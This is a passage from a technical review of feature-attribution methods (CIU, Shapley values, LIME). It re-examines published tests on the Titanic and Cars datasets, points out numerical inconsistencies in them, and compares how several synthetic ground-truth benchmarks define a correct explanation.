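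The complaint about positive bars is weak because Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. *Counterfactual, Contrastive, and Hierarchical Explanations with Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2023) gives the average for this dataset as 32.5%. If the 2021 forest had a similar average, the boy's Shapley values had to total about 0.606 − 0.325 = 0.28. The positive values would then outweigh the negative ones by about 28 percentage points, though any single feature's value could still be positive or negative. A clearly positive total also meets the first criterion as worded.

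The authors probably expected more negative bars because CIU produces them. With 0.5 as the neutral utility, CIU gives a feature negative influence whenever its value puts the prediction in the lower half of the range that the feature can produce, regardless of where the average passenger falls. In the demonstration paper that gives the 32.5% average, Främling uses 0.325 as the neutral utility. This change would make the influence of the boy's fare positive in his published CIU values, leaving only two of his seven features negative, his sex and the absence of parents.

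On Boston, Främling and colleagues counted the same pattern in favour of Shapley values, because the predicted price was almost the highest possible. The model predicted 49.7 thousand dollars, against an average of 22.5 thousand, and most of the Shapley values were positive. But the predictions for the house and the boy are both well above the averages for their datasets, so the Shapley values must sum to a positive number in both cases.

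The result for LIME is more informative. The paper describes LIME as drawing its artificial cases from the whole dataset, independently of the case it explains, and warns that globally important features can hide locally important ones. Sex on the Titanic fits that warning because it made less difference to survival among children than among adults. In the Board of Trade figures, 74% of women and 20% of men survived, a gap of 54 points. Among children the gap was 17 points (28 of 45 girls and 29 of 64 boys survived). Most artificial passengers are adults, so a linear model fitted to them will tend to give sex the importance it has for adults, even when the case being explained is an eight-year-old boy. LIME's distance weights should correct for this, but they may be too weak.

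LIME also groups passengers too coarsely to detect any benefit from travelling with a parent. Its chart labels put the boy in the groups "parch <= 2.25" and "sibsp <= 2", where parch counts parents and children aboard and sibsp counts siblings and spouses. LIME therefore treats a boy with no parents aboard exactly like a boy with one or two. The two limits are a quarter of the largest values, 9 and 8, so the software seems to have cut each range into four equal widths. It presumably did this because so many people have the value 0 that quartiles would coincide.

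Other LIME software might have given a different result. *Code Examples in R*, a page of notes that sets up LIME for the same boy, lists three packages. The *lime* package, which Främling and colleagues used, divides numeric variables at their quartiles. *localModel* uses what-if profiles, and *iml* works directly on continuous values. The test therefore evaluated one package with its default settings rather than LIME in general.

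### The global rankings

Främling's 2023 paper is the most detailed of the Titanic tests, and it reports numbers, while the 2021 paper has only charts. Främling trained the forest on three quarters of the 2,179 rows, then ranked the features globally in three ways, repeating each 50 times. In each repetition, he averaged CIU's importances and the absolute Shapley values over 500 randomly chosen people.

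| Feature | Permutation importance | CIU importance | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Class | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| Age | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| Fare | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.107 |
| Port | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Siblings and spouses | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Parents and children | 0.089 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

Permutation importance and Shapley values rank the features in the same order, but CIU ranks class above sex. This contradicts Främling's statement that all methods agree on the order. The CIU values for class and sex differ by 0.018, and the paper gives spreads of only 0.004 and 0.005 for them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

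A likely reason is that CIU takes the highest and lowest outputs over all of a feature's values. Sex has two values and class has seven, and each added category can widen the range but never narrow it. For a passenger, the range for class also includes what the forest would predict if he were a stoker or a waiter. A ranking based only on first, second and third class might put sex first again.

In a tutorial, ModelOriented, the group behind DALEX, shuffled each feature of its own Titanic random forest to measure the feature's importance. Sex came first, followed by class, age and fare. This ranking agrees with the other two columns.

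Främling finds the Shapley share for sex, 0.479, "surprisingly high compared to the other methods". The permutation column may be misleading him. His paper repeats the comparison on the Adult income data, where race scores 0.0% with both CIU and Shapley values but 7.6% with permutation importance, whose top feature scores only 10.0%. A feature that the model ignores should score zero, so the permutation scores seem to have a minimum well above zero. This would happen if the software divided the error after shuffling a feature by the error before, because an ignored feature would then score 1 rather than 0.

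If the Titanic column has a similar floor, the permutation scores understate the differences between features. If parents and children contribute nothing, their score of 0.089 is the floor. Subtracting it from every row leaves 0.155 for sex out of a total of 0.376, or 41%, compared with 20% for class, 18% for age and 17% for fare. The share for sex is then much closer to the Shapley figure than to CIU's, and it fits the success of the rule "females live, males die".

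The CIU column has a scaling problem too. Främling says he divided the permutation and Shapley scores by their totals but left CIU's importances alone because they already run from 0 to 1. Nothing in CIU's definition makes the importances of a forest's features add up to 1, yet the printed ones add up to 0.999, and those on Adult to 100.0%, so they have evidently been rescaled as well.

Främling notes that age is clearly more important for Johnny D (0.637) than globally (0.227), as one would expect for a child, but the two figures are on different scales. The boy's seven importances add up to 1.967, so his age would score 0.637 / 1.967 = 0.32 on the global scale. Age is still more important for him than it is globally, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2.8.

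The paper also reported that on Titanic, CIU's global importances took 6,463 seconds to compute, compared with 15,009 for Shapley values and 203 for permutation importance.

### Johnny D's numbers

The local part of the test explains the forest's prediction of 63.6% for the boy. In the table below, the last column gives Shapley values from Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. Those values explain the prediction of 42.2% from their own forest. The other columns come from Främling.

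| Feature | CIU importance | CIU utility | CIU influence | Shapley value | LIME | Shapley value, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: male | 0.334 | 0 | −0.334 | −0.070 | −0.419 | −0.094 |
| Age: 8 | 0.637 | 0.899 | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.203 | 0.253 |
| Class: first | 0.212 | 0.698 | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Fare: 72 | 0.210 | 0.373 | −0.060 | −0.056 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| Port | 0.074 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.096 | −0.003 |
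| Siblings and spouses: 0 | 0.256 | 0.992 | 0.252 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Parents and children: 0 | 0.244 | 0.332 | −0.244 | −0.011 | 0.023 | −0.010 |

Främling concludes that Shapley values seem to over-emphasise age and LIME seems to over-emphasise sex. His table doesn't support the 2021 complaint about signs, because his Shapley values and CIU's influences have the same sign for all seven features. LIME's signs differ from both on fare and on parents and children.

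The last row contains an error, almost certainly in the utility of 0.332. With an importance of 0.244, that utility gives an influence of −0.082 on the table's doubled scale, or −0.041 without the doubling. The printed influence of −0.244 requires a utility of 0. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, report a utility of 0 and the same importance for a boy with the same predicted probability. The error matters to a reader who wants to know what would have helped the boy, because a utility of 0 means that having no parents or children aboard was the worst value he could have.

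The Shapley column has a bigger problem. Its values add up to 0.754, which is more than the boy's predicted probability of 0.636. They should add up to that probability minus the average prediction, or about 0.636 − 0.325 = 0.31. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap, because the column is an average over 50 runs. The Adult case in the same paper has the same problem. Its Shapley values add up to 0.829 for a prediction of 0.863, which would make the average prediction about 3%, but about a quarter of the people in the dataset earn more than 50,000 dollars.

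The Shapley values look right on the paper's artificial nonlinear function, where they should total about −0.08 and total −0.075. Whatever inflated the numbers affected the two classification tasks but not this one. The paper describes rescaling only for the global scores. If Främling had also divided the local values in each run by the sum of their absolute values, the absolute values of the averages could not sum to more than 1. They sum to 0.92 on Adult but 1.03 on Titanic, so this rescaling doesn't explain both columns. The Titanic code in Främling's *R implementation of Contextual Importance and Utility for Explainable AI* doesn't explain the inflation either, since it plots the Shapley values as the *iml* package returns them.

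Whatever the cause, comparing the two columns for age is unfair because CIU's 0.508 is on the doubled scale. Without the doubling, it is 0.637 × (0.899 − 0.5) = 0.25, a difference in probability, which is also the unit of a Shapley value. If the Shapley values are wrong only in scale, shrinking them to the required total of 0.31 makes the value for age 0.31 as well. The two methods then give age 0.25 and 0.31, which are too close to suggest that either method exaggerates.

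CIU's figures also support a long bar for age. An importance of 0.637 and a utility of 0.899 mean that changing only the boy's age could take his chance of survival as low as 6% or as high as 70%. Most people aboard were adults, so the average passenger's age was much less favourable than his. The what-if plot is steep for age, and a Shapley value of about 0.3 is well within the 57 points by which changing his age could lower his chance.

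The methods differ much more on the other features, and much of the difference comes from the reference level each one uses. Switching the boy's sex would raise his predicted probability of survival from 0.636 to 0.970. CIU compares him with the midpoint of that range, 0.803, so being male contributes −0.167. A Shapley calculation weights the sexes by how common they are, and 78% of those aboard were male. If sex is the last feature added, the expected output before it is 0.78 × 0.636 + 0.22 × 0.970 = 0.709, and adding that he is male lowers it by only 0.073. The Shapley effect is smaller because most of the others aboard were also male.

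The same applies to travelling without parents or children, the most common situation aboard. Its Shapley value is close to zero. The notes to Främling's code call the resulting impression that the feature is unimportant "clearly wrong based on the CIU explanation", but the value gives that impression only if it is read as a measure of importance.

### The boy in the textbook

Biecek and Burzykowski use Johnny D to demonstrate methods and don't rank them. Their numbers are still a useful check because their Shapley values add up properly. The seven values in *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* total 0.187, which is the difference between their forest's prediction for the boy (0.422) and its average prediction (0.235). Age has by far the largest value, 0.253, which is more than the whole difference, and the negative value for sex cancels part of it. This is further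 evidence that a dominant bar for age comes from the model and the definition of Shapley values rather than from a fault in Främling's software.

The chapter also shows that a Shapley value, as an average over feature orders, can hide contributions of opposite sign. In 25 random orders, age always contributed positively and sex negatively, but the contributions of fare and class could change sign depending on which features came before them. *Example: Titanic dataset*, a set of reading notes on the textbook, shows one order. Adding the boy's age first raises the prediction from 0.235 to 0.505. Adding his class raises it to 0.591, and adding his fare then lowers it to 0.544. Averaged over orders, fare's contribution is slightly positive. The chapter attributes the sign changes to an interaction between fare and class, and advises caution in interpreting their separate values.

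An average prediction of 0.235 is well below the 32% of people who survived. *R code examples* shows another forest, fitted as a regression to the same 2,207 rows, with an average prediction of 0.322. The reference level therefore depends on the forest, and the 2021 paper doesn't report the level for its own forest. If it were 0.235 instead of 0.325, the boy's Shapley values in that test would have to total 0.37, which strengthens the case for mostly positive bars.

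Främling's code notes and Patil and Främling both state that they use the textbook's boy and model, but the boy and the model each differ from the textbook's. The boy's predicted chance of survival is 42.2% in the textbook and 63.6% in the code notes. The boys' different ports explain little of this gap, because CIU gives port an importance of only 0.074, so moving the boy to the worst port would still leave him at 56%. The rest of the gap must come from the forest. Främling's code trains a new one after dropping every row with a missing value, which leaves 2,179 rows. The code notes also contain results from two different forests, since the boy's chance is 63.6% in the text and 66.6% in the printed output.

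Outside this group of papers, Titanic is mostly used for demonstrations. The KNIME workflow, last edited in January 2026, ends by combining the three methods' results for one sample row in an interactive view. Users can see that the charts differ, but the workflow gives no criterion for deciding which is better.

### Grouped features on Titanic

According to the py-ciu documentation, CIU needs groups of features to give "correct" explanations when features depend on one another, as they do in Titanic. These groups are called intermediate concepts. CIU varies all the features in a group at once and calculates their joint importance and utility. By this standard, the single-feature CIU values in the 2021 and 2023 tests are not the best explanations the method can give.

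Patil and Främling tried the idea on the Titanic and UCI Cars datasets. Their theory comes from cooperative games in which players form small coalitions that then combine into larger ones. The experiments are illustrations, and the paper doesn't include a user study or any measure of explanation quality, although its title is a question about whether groups aid explainability. Patil and Främling left out a comparison with Shapley values, arguing that influences can mislead, as when two features in a group push in opposite directions and cancel out.

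For the boy with the 63.6% chance, they combined fare and class into WEALTH, and the two counts of relatives into FAMILY:

| Group or feature | Importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.642 | 0.897 |
| FAMILY | 0.498 | 0.51 |
| WEALTH | 0.388 | 0.526 |
| Sex | 0.334 | 0 |
| Port | 0.074 | 1 |

The two counts of relatives have importances of 0.256 and 0.244, each below that of sex. Grouped as FAMILY, they have a joint importance of 0.498, which is higher than that of sex. The paper stresses that a group's importance is not simply the sum of its parts, but the example hardly shows this, because the separate importances in FAMILY add up to 0.500. Those in WEALTH add up to 0.378, and their joint importance is 0.388.

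The near-match for FAMILY arises because having no siblings aboard is almost the best value for the boy, while having no parents aboard is the worst. Changing the number of siblings can lower his probability to about 0.38, and changing the number of parents can raise it to 0.88. The joint range has the same two endpoints, so it is just the separate ranges laid end to end. A passenger with middling values for both counts would have been a better test of whether the group captures anything that the single features miss.

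Some of the numbers here are also inconsistent. The authors give joint influences of 0.08 for FAMILY and 0.04 for WEALTH, but their formula and the values in the table yield 0.005 and 0.010, or 0.010 and 0.020 with the doubled scale. The correct values strengthen their argument that a near-zero influence can hide a large importance. They also describe the boy's fare of 72 pounds as "average", with a utility of 0.434, in the basic explanation, but as "bad", with a utility of 0.281, in the explanation of WEALTH. CIU estimates the range for fare from random samples, and a different sample can evidently change the verbal rating.

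### The one test on Cars

The car example in Patil and Främling uses a random forest and car number 1098, which is labelled very good in the dataset. They report that the car scores well on every feature that matters much, and that having two doors is "less good" but matters less. They also say the charts agree well with the model's output for all four classes. They give no other assessment and don't report the forest's accuracy.

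The authors describe the original rule set as unknown. In fact Bohanec published its lookup tables, so anyone can work out what a perfect explanation of the rule would look like for this car. In the order of the UCI file, row 1,098 is a car with a medium buying price and medium maintenance price, two doors, four seats, a big boot and high safety. There are 15 ways to change one feature:

| Feature | Present value | Changes that keep the car "very good" | Changes that don't |
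|---|---|---|---|
| Buying price | medium | low | high, very high |
| Maintenance price | medium | low | high, very high |
| Doors | 2 | 3, 4, 5 or more | none |
| Persons | 4 | more | 2 |
| Luggage boot | big | none | small, medium |
| Safety | high | none | low, medium |

If the output is 1 for "very good" and 0 for anything else, CIU applied to the rule itself gives five features an importance and utility of 1, and the doors an importance of 0. The forest's chart matches this in showing good values for the five features, but it wrongly shows two doors as "less good". Under the rule, a third or fourth door would not change this car's rating.

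The disagreement may come from the forest rather than from CIU. Two-door cars are rated very good less often in the table as a whole, and a forest can learn that pattern and apply it slightly to a car whose rating doesn't depend on the number of doors. CIU would then be describing the forest correctly. Checking this would take four calls to the model, one for each possible number of doors, but the paper doesn't report those predictions.

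Choosing a very good car also makes the test easy, since nearly every feature matters on its own. The 192 cars with low safety and room for only two people would be harder, because CIU gives each of their features an importance of 0 under the rule. Varying features together, in the groups that Patil and Främling took from the original model, can reveal that they matter. One group, TECH, combines safety with COMFORT, which covers doors, persons and boot. Unless the car's overall price is very high, varying all of TECH at once can make the car acceptable, so TECH gets an importance of 1.

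A user who then opens TECH to see what is wrong finds zeros for both comfort and safety, because the car has two seats and low safety, and improving either one alone doesn't make it acceptable. The grouped explanation correctly identifies the car's technical quality as the problem, but its next level doesn't show that both safety and seating have to change.

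## Ground truth: what an explanation can be right about

In Patil and Främling's chart for car 1098, having two doors counts slightly against the car. Under the published rule it makes no difference. Whether the chart is wrong depends on what it ought to match. Ground truth is whatever a tester compares an explanation with to decide whether it is correct, and there are three candidates:

- the labelling process, meaning the rule or the events that produced the labels in the data;
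- the trained model, meaning how its output responds to its inputs;
- the method's own definition, meaning the exact value of the quantity it sets out to calculate, such as a Shapley value.

An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another. If the forest learned a slight preference for more doors, the chart describes the forest correctly but not the rule. Främling's Shapley values for Johnny D don't fit the definition of Shapley values, because they add up to 0.754 when they should total about 0.31. A reader can find that error from the prediction and the average prediction, without knowing anything about the Titanic.

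### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each suits a different purpose. Interventional values describe how a particular model behaves, while conditional values, which they call observational, also reflect correlations in the data.

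They illustrate the difference with the linear model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, for a case where every feature equals 1 and has an average of 0. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. Now suppose each feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x3 to 0.8, so learning x2 first adds 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 to the expected output. Learning x2 after x3 adds only 0.4. The conditional value of x2 is the average of these two amounts, 2.4, and the value of x3 falls to 2.6. At a correlation of 1, they would get 2.5 each, although the model still gives x3 more weight.

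A conditional value can even be nonzero for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so that feature's interventional value is zero. When they included it among the features to explain, its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs, and the other features received less credit. Crediting body mass index is false as a description of the model. It could still help an auditor look for proxies, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks exist.

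Their next two experiments favor different methods. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which LendingClub borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

That result follows from the model's linearity. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, so the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that amount. The interventional ranking therefore produces the largest possible drop at every step. Chen and colleagues give much the same reason. The experiment shows what interventional values are good for, but a conditional ranking could at best have tied with the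 interventional one.

The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. It simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so the genes that mattered were known. The experiment then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, even if they matter. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values return some of the credit to the dropped genes.

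Conditional values also give credit to features that have no effect themselves but are correlated with features that do. Being true to the data therefore means reflecting its correlations, which is a weaker standard than reflecting the process that produced it. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, also improved the gene ranking, using interventional values instead of conditional ones.

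Their argument answers the objection that having two versions makes Shapley values incoherent, but it doesn't make conditional values easier to compute. Their own algorithm assumes that the features are normally distributed, and Titanic's class and port are not. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy".

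### What the Cars rule settles

Bohanec's lookup tables show how the Cars labels were produced, but not how a model trained on those labels makes its predictions, because many different models can fit the same labels. A forest that classifies 97% of the 1,728 cars correctly gets about 52 wrong, and an explanation that matches the tables can't correctly explain those errors. For the other 1,676 cars, the forest may have predicted the right label from the wrong features.

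Cars has an advantage over nearly every other dataset here because its table contains every possible combination of feature values. This means 1,728 predictions are enough to compare a model with the rule completely. If every predicted class matches, the model and the rule are the same classifier. But explanation methods usually explain a probability rather than a class, and a random forest's probability for a car can change with the number of doors while its predicted class stays correct.

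How a tester codes the features also matters. If the tester codes low, medium and high safety as a numeric feature with values 1, 2 and 3, the model also gives outputs for a safety of 2.5, which no car has. CIU samples such values when it searches for the highest and lowest output, but the rule doesn't define an output for them.

Chen and colleagues discuss the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values. Testing on Cars can't inform this choice either, because its features are independent, which makes the two identical. They can differ on Titanic, where fare depends on class, but Titanic has no published rule to check them against.

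A tester can write the lookup tables as a program and explain that program directly, so that the model and the labelling process are the same. Even then, the attributions don't have a single correct value.

### A car with two faults

A car is unacceptable if it has two seats or low safety, and 192 cars have both faults. To keep the arithmetic short, we reduce the rule to these two faults, so that the output is 1 (unacceptable) if a car has at least one of them and 0 otherwise. We then take a car with both faults.

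Fixing either fault alone leaves the output at 1, so both CIU importances are 0.

The Shapley values here assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, as they are in Cars. A car has neither fault with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the average output is 5/9. Learning about either fault raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 4/9, and learning about the other then adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each Shapley value is 2/9.

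LIME gives another pair of numbers. If it draws artificial cars evenly from the table and ignores its distance weights, each coefficient is the average output with the fault minus the average output without it. All two-seat cars are unacceptable and so are a third of the others, so the coefficient is 2/3. The fitted line then predicts 1.44 for this car, even though no output exceeds 1. A narrow neighbourhood would bring both coefficients closer to 0, since the most similar cars still have one of the faults and are all unacceptable.

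| Measure | Two seats | Low safety | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIU importance | 0 | 0 | How far can the output move if only this feature changes? |
| Shapley value | 2/9 | 2/9 | What is this feature's average share of the rise from 5/9 to 1? |
| Létoffé and colleagues' corrected score | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is this feature's share in guaranteeing the verdict? |
| LIME coefficient, no distance weights | 2/3 | 2/3 | How much more often are cars with this fault unacceptable than cars without it? |

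We know the function, the car and the population exactly, and all of these figures are calculated correctly. They differ because "responsible for the verdict" has more than one meaning. CIU's zeros are the right answer for a seller who wants to know which single repair would make the car acceptable, since none would. But they would mislead an auditor who asks whether low safety was enough to reject the car, because it was. Neither pair of numbers shows the seller that fixing both faults would make the car acceptable. CIU's joint importance of 1 does, but the seller has to know to ask for it.

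Comparing this car with a safer one shows how the meanings differ. If safety were medium, having two seats would be the car's only fault. The CIU importance of seats would be 1 and their Shapley value 5/9, while the Shapley value of safety would be −1/9. When safety drops to low, the Shapley value of seats falls to 2/9 and their CIU importance to 0, even though having two seats is still sufficient for rejection.

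A car's Shapley values also depend on what the other cars are like. If each fault occurred independently in only one car in ten, the average output would be 0.19 and each fault would get a Shapley value of 0.405, even though the rule and the car were the same.

In his theory paper on CIU, Främling uses his logical OR example to argue that an explanation of a nonlinear model should not have to be additive. That is reasonable, but in this example both inputs get a score of zero, and the user still has to work out why the output is 1.

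### Standards that a method cannot fail

Främling and colleagues judged all three methods by what-if plots. CIU calculates its importance and utility from those same plots, so its results will match them unless it samples a plot badly. Shapley values can differ from the plots because they average over cases that the plot for one passenger doesn't include.

Främling presents this as an advantage. He writes that CIU's faithfulness is "guaranteed" because CIU doesn't build a simpler model to imitate the black box, and that it depends only on how accurately CIU estimates the highest and lowest outputs. He adds that a user can read CIU's values directly from a graph. Both points are true, and the second is useful for checking a chart by hand, but they guarantee only that CIU reports its own quantities correctly. For the car with two faults, the importances are zero, which matches the flat what-if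 plots.

What-if plots are still a good way to check whether software computes CIU according to its definition. A plot for Johnny D would show whether having no parents aboard was the worst value he could have, and so whether the printed utility of 0.332 was a mistake. But using the same plot to rank CIU above SHAP measures how closely SHAP resembles CIU.

Other standards have the same weakness. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues judge SHAP and LIME against another attribution method, AddCBR, which reasons from similar past cases. They apply this to predicting flight take-off delays. They generate synthetic data that imitates the original data, train a model on it, and explain the model with AddCBR, which uses the model's parameters to produce attributions in the same form as SHAP's and LIME's.

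Islam and colleagues defend AddCBR as a baseline that is interpretable and aligned with the model. They also removed features one at a time and found that the predictions changed as AddCBR's attributions implied. This result gives some outside support for evaluating other methods against AddCBR, which would otherwise be an arbitrary choice. A high score for SHAP still shows mainly that it resembles AddCBR.

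### Tests built to have known answers

Several researchers have built artificial models or datasets so they could derive the correct attributions in advance, and each had to decide what "correct" means.

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) notes that explanation has no universally accepted definition, so evaluations usually measure how well an explanation reproduces the black box's classifications. He instead generates transparent synthetic classifiers, whose reasons for each decision are known in advance, and scores the explanations against those reasons.

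For tables, however, the "reason" is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature, according to Carmichael and Scheirer's *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021). They object that a feature's slope can have the opposite sign to its contribution. Take the model 1 − x, with x averaging 0.5. At x = 0.2 the slope is −1, but the low value of x raises the output 0.3 above average. The correct Shapley value, 0.3, would be counted as having the wrong sign if the gradient were the ground truth.

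Carmichael and Scheirer use models that are sums of separate terms, and the ground truth is what each term adds to the output. They argue that this comes from the model's real structure, whereas most scores rely on rules of thumb about how explanations should behave. When a term combines several features, they compare only the total for the group, and report separately how closely the features in the explanation match those in the model's terms. On thousands of synthetic models, SHAP did better than LIME and the other methods they tried, but every method began to fail as the models gained more features and more complex interactions.

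Leaving a shared term undivided is honest, but the framework then can't distinguish between explanations in the hardest cases. The car's two faults form a single term, so an explanation that assigns 2/9 to each fault would score the same as one that assigns 4/9 to one fault and nothing to the other.

Another benchmark uses exact Shapley values as the ground truth. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets with known feature distributions. They use these distributions to compute a trained model's exact Shapley values, by default the conditional ones, and correlate them with a method's attributions. They argue that many methods explicitly aim to approximate Shapley values and should therefore be judged by how close they come to the exact values.

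In the benchmark's main example, a neural network learned a nonlinear function of features with correlations of 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that models the dependence between features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the exact conditional values. Ordinary SHAP had 0.81, LIME 0.71 and breakDown −0.13. The breakDown result is slightly worse than random numbers, although the method came first on one of the benchmark's perturbation scores. SHAPR's lead is evidence that it estimates conditional values better than SHAP, but not that it explains the network better, since SHAP estimates something closer to the interventional values.

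To get closer to real data, Liu and colleagues also generated artificial wines with the same correlations as real ones and labelled them according to the most similar real wines. SHAPR again scored highest, at 0.95, compared with 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real data, and say that only human trials can fully validate an explanation method.

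Cars needs no such simulation because its feature distribution is known exactly. XAI-Bench adds control over the correlations between features, which are always zero in Cars.

Exact Shapley values describe whatever the trained network does, including its mistakes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network performs one simple operation, such as a weighted sum, a logical OR, or a switch that changes another feature's weight. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee that the model behaves as the tester expects. Ground truth derived from the data alone may not describe a trained model, because many models can fit the same data while using the features differently.

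For most of the networks, the ground truth is the change in output when a feature is set to a baseline value, usually 0. The paper gives three reasons for using a baseline: most attribution methods already use one, it captures a feature's full effect instead of only the slope nearby, and zero is generally considered neutral.

The benchmark's formula gives odd results when features interact. Suppose the output is a feature x times a weight, and a switch sets the weight to 1 when off and 3 when on. With x = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. The ground truth for x is 6 − 0 = 6. For the switch, the formula first sets x to 0, after which the switch has no effect, so its ground truth is always 0, even though turning it off would cut the output from 6 to 2. Exact Shapley values with the same baseline would be 4 for x and 2 for the switch, and the benchmark would count both as errors.

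This probably explains part of the result for Shapley value sampling, an estimator that averages over random feature orders. On the hand-built interaction networks, its squared error was 0.073, compared with 0.000 for DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

| Squared error on hand-built networks | Weighted sum | Interaction | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
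| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

The weighted sum can't separate the methods, as expected from the earlier linear example. In the OR column, however, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP differ in error by a factor of 35, even though they estimate the same kind of quantity. This suggests an estimation problem rather than different definitions of the correct explanation.

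The benchmark also exposed a bug in the implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library. In one network, some features can't affect the predicted class, so they should get no attribution, but Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on them. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0.000. This finding doesn't depend on how "responsible" is defined, since any sensible definition gives those features zero attribution.

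They ran the same tests on trained networks. Errors usually rose, which the researchers expected because a trained network may not follow the intended rule. But some errors fell. When one feature cancelled another, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.061 on the trained ones. The researchers suspect that the cancellation drives the slopes inside a hand-built network to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. They accept that results on a hand-built network may therefore not carry over to trained ones.

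The most recent of these benchmarks, in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), again derives the ground truth from the labelling process. It has three synthetic tasks, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Only five or six features affect the label. In each task, a formula computes a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise is added. A feature's true attribution is the absolute value of its deviation from the mean times the slope of the class score with respect to that feature, rescaled so that the attributions sum to 1.

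Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five methods, including his own, AGOP-IxG. InputXGradient multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the network's output. AGOP-IxG does nearly the same, but first filters the slopes through a pattern averaged over the training data. The table gives the average rank correlation with the ground truth for four of the methods.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
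|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| InputXGradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Katakam defends synthetic ground truth by pointing out that real tables have none, and that expert approval and agreement between methods are circular substitutes. He scored only cases that the network classified correctly, because a network that answers wrongly may have used different features from the formula. This precaution is sensible but insufficient, since a network can also use different features and still answer correctly.

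The low scores of InputXGradient suggest that this happened. The features average about zero, so InputXGradient calculates for the network almost exactly what the ground truth calculates for the formula. If the network had learned the formula, InputXGradient would score close to 1. On the linear task it scores 0.521, although the network is right 92% of the time, so most of the shortfall must come from differences between the network and the formula. AGOP-IxG scores higher because its filter removes some of those differences, which makes its explanations more faithful to the labelling process but possibly less faithful to the network.

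Even a perfect classifier could fail this test, because the labels it learns from don't determine the ground truth. Each label depends only on which class has the highest score, so adding 2x0, for example, to all three scores would change the slopes, and therefore the ground truth for x0, without changing any label.

Katakam also counts attribution to the irrelevant features as error. By this measure, SHAP does much worse than AGOP-IxG on the sparse task, with 41% of its attribution on those features compared with 24%. But the network reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so it must have memorised some of that noise, possibly by using the irrelevant features. If so, part of SHAP's 41% correctly describes the network. Katakam acknowledges this possibility for misclassified cases, but it also applies to correctly classified ones.

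The car with two faults shows how much these definitions differ. The table shows the result of applying each definition to the reduced rule. Seats and safety are treated as numbers for definitions that use a slope.

| Benchmark | Correct answer for two seats and low safety |
|---|---|
| Guidotti, slope of the model | 0 and 0 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, terms of a sum | any two values with the right total |
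| Liu and colleagues, exact Shapley values | 2/9 and 2/9 |
| Lee and colleagues, special rule for a logical OR | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Katakam, distance from average times slope | 0 and 0, which can't be rescaled to add up to 1 |

The XAI-Units rule for a logical OR divides the change in output equally among the inputs that have to switch. When every input is true, the rule gives the same result for a logical AND, even though switching any one input changes the output of an AND but not of an OR. CIU gives each input an importance of 1 for the AND and 0 for the OR. Its zeros for the car match the two definitions based on slopes only by coincidence. For a two-seat car with medium safety, the slopes are still 0, but the CIU importance of seats is 1.

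## Faithfulness scores based on changing the inputs

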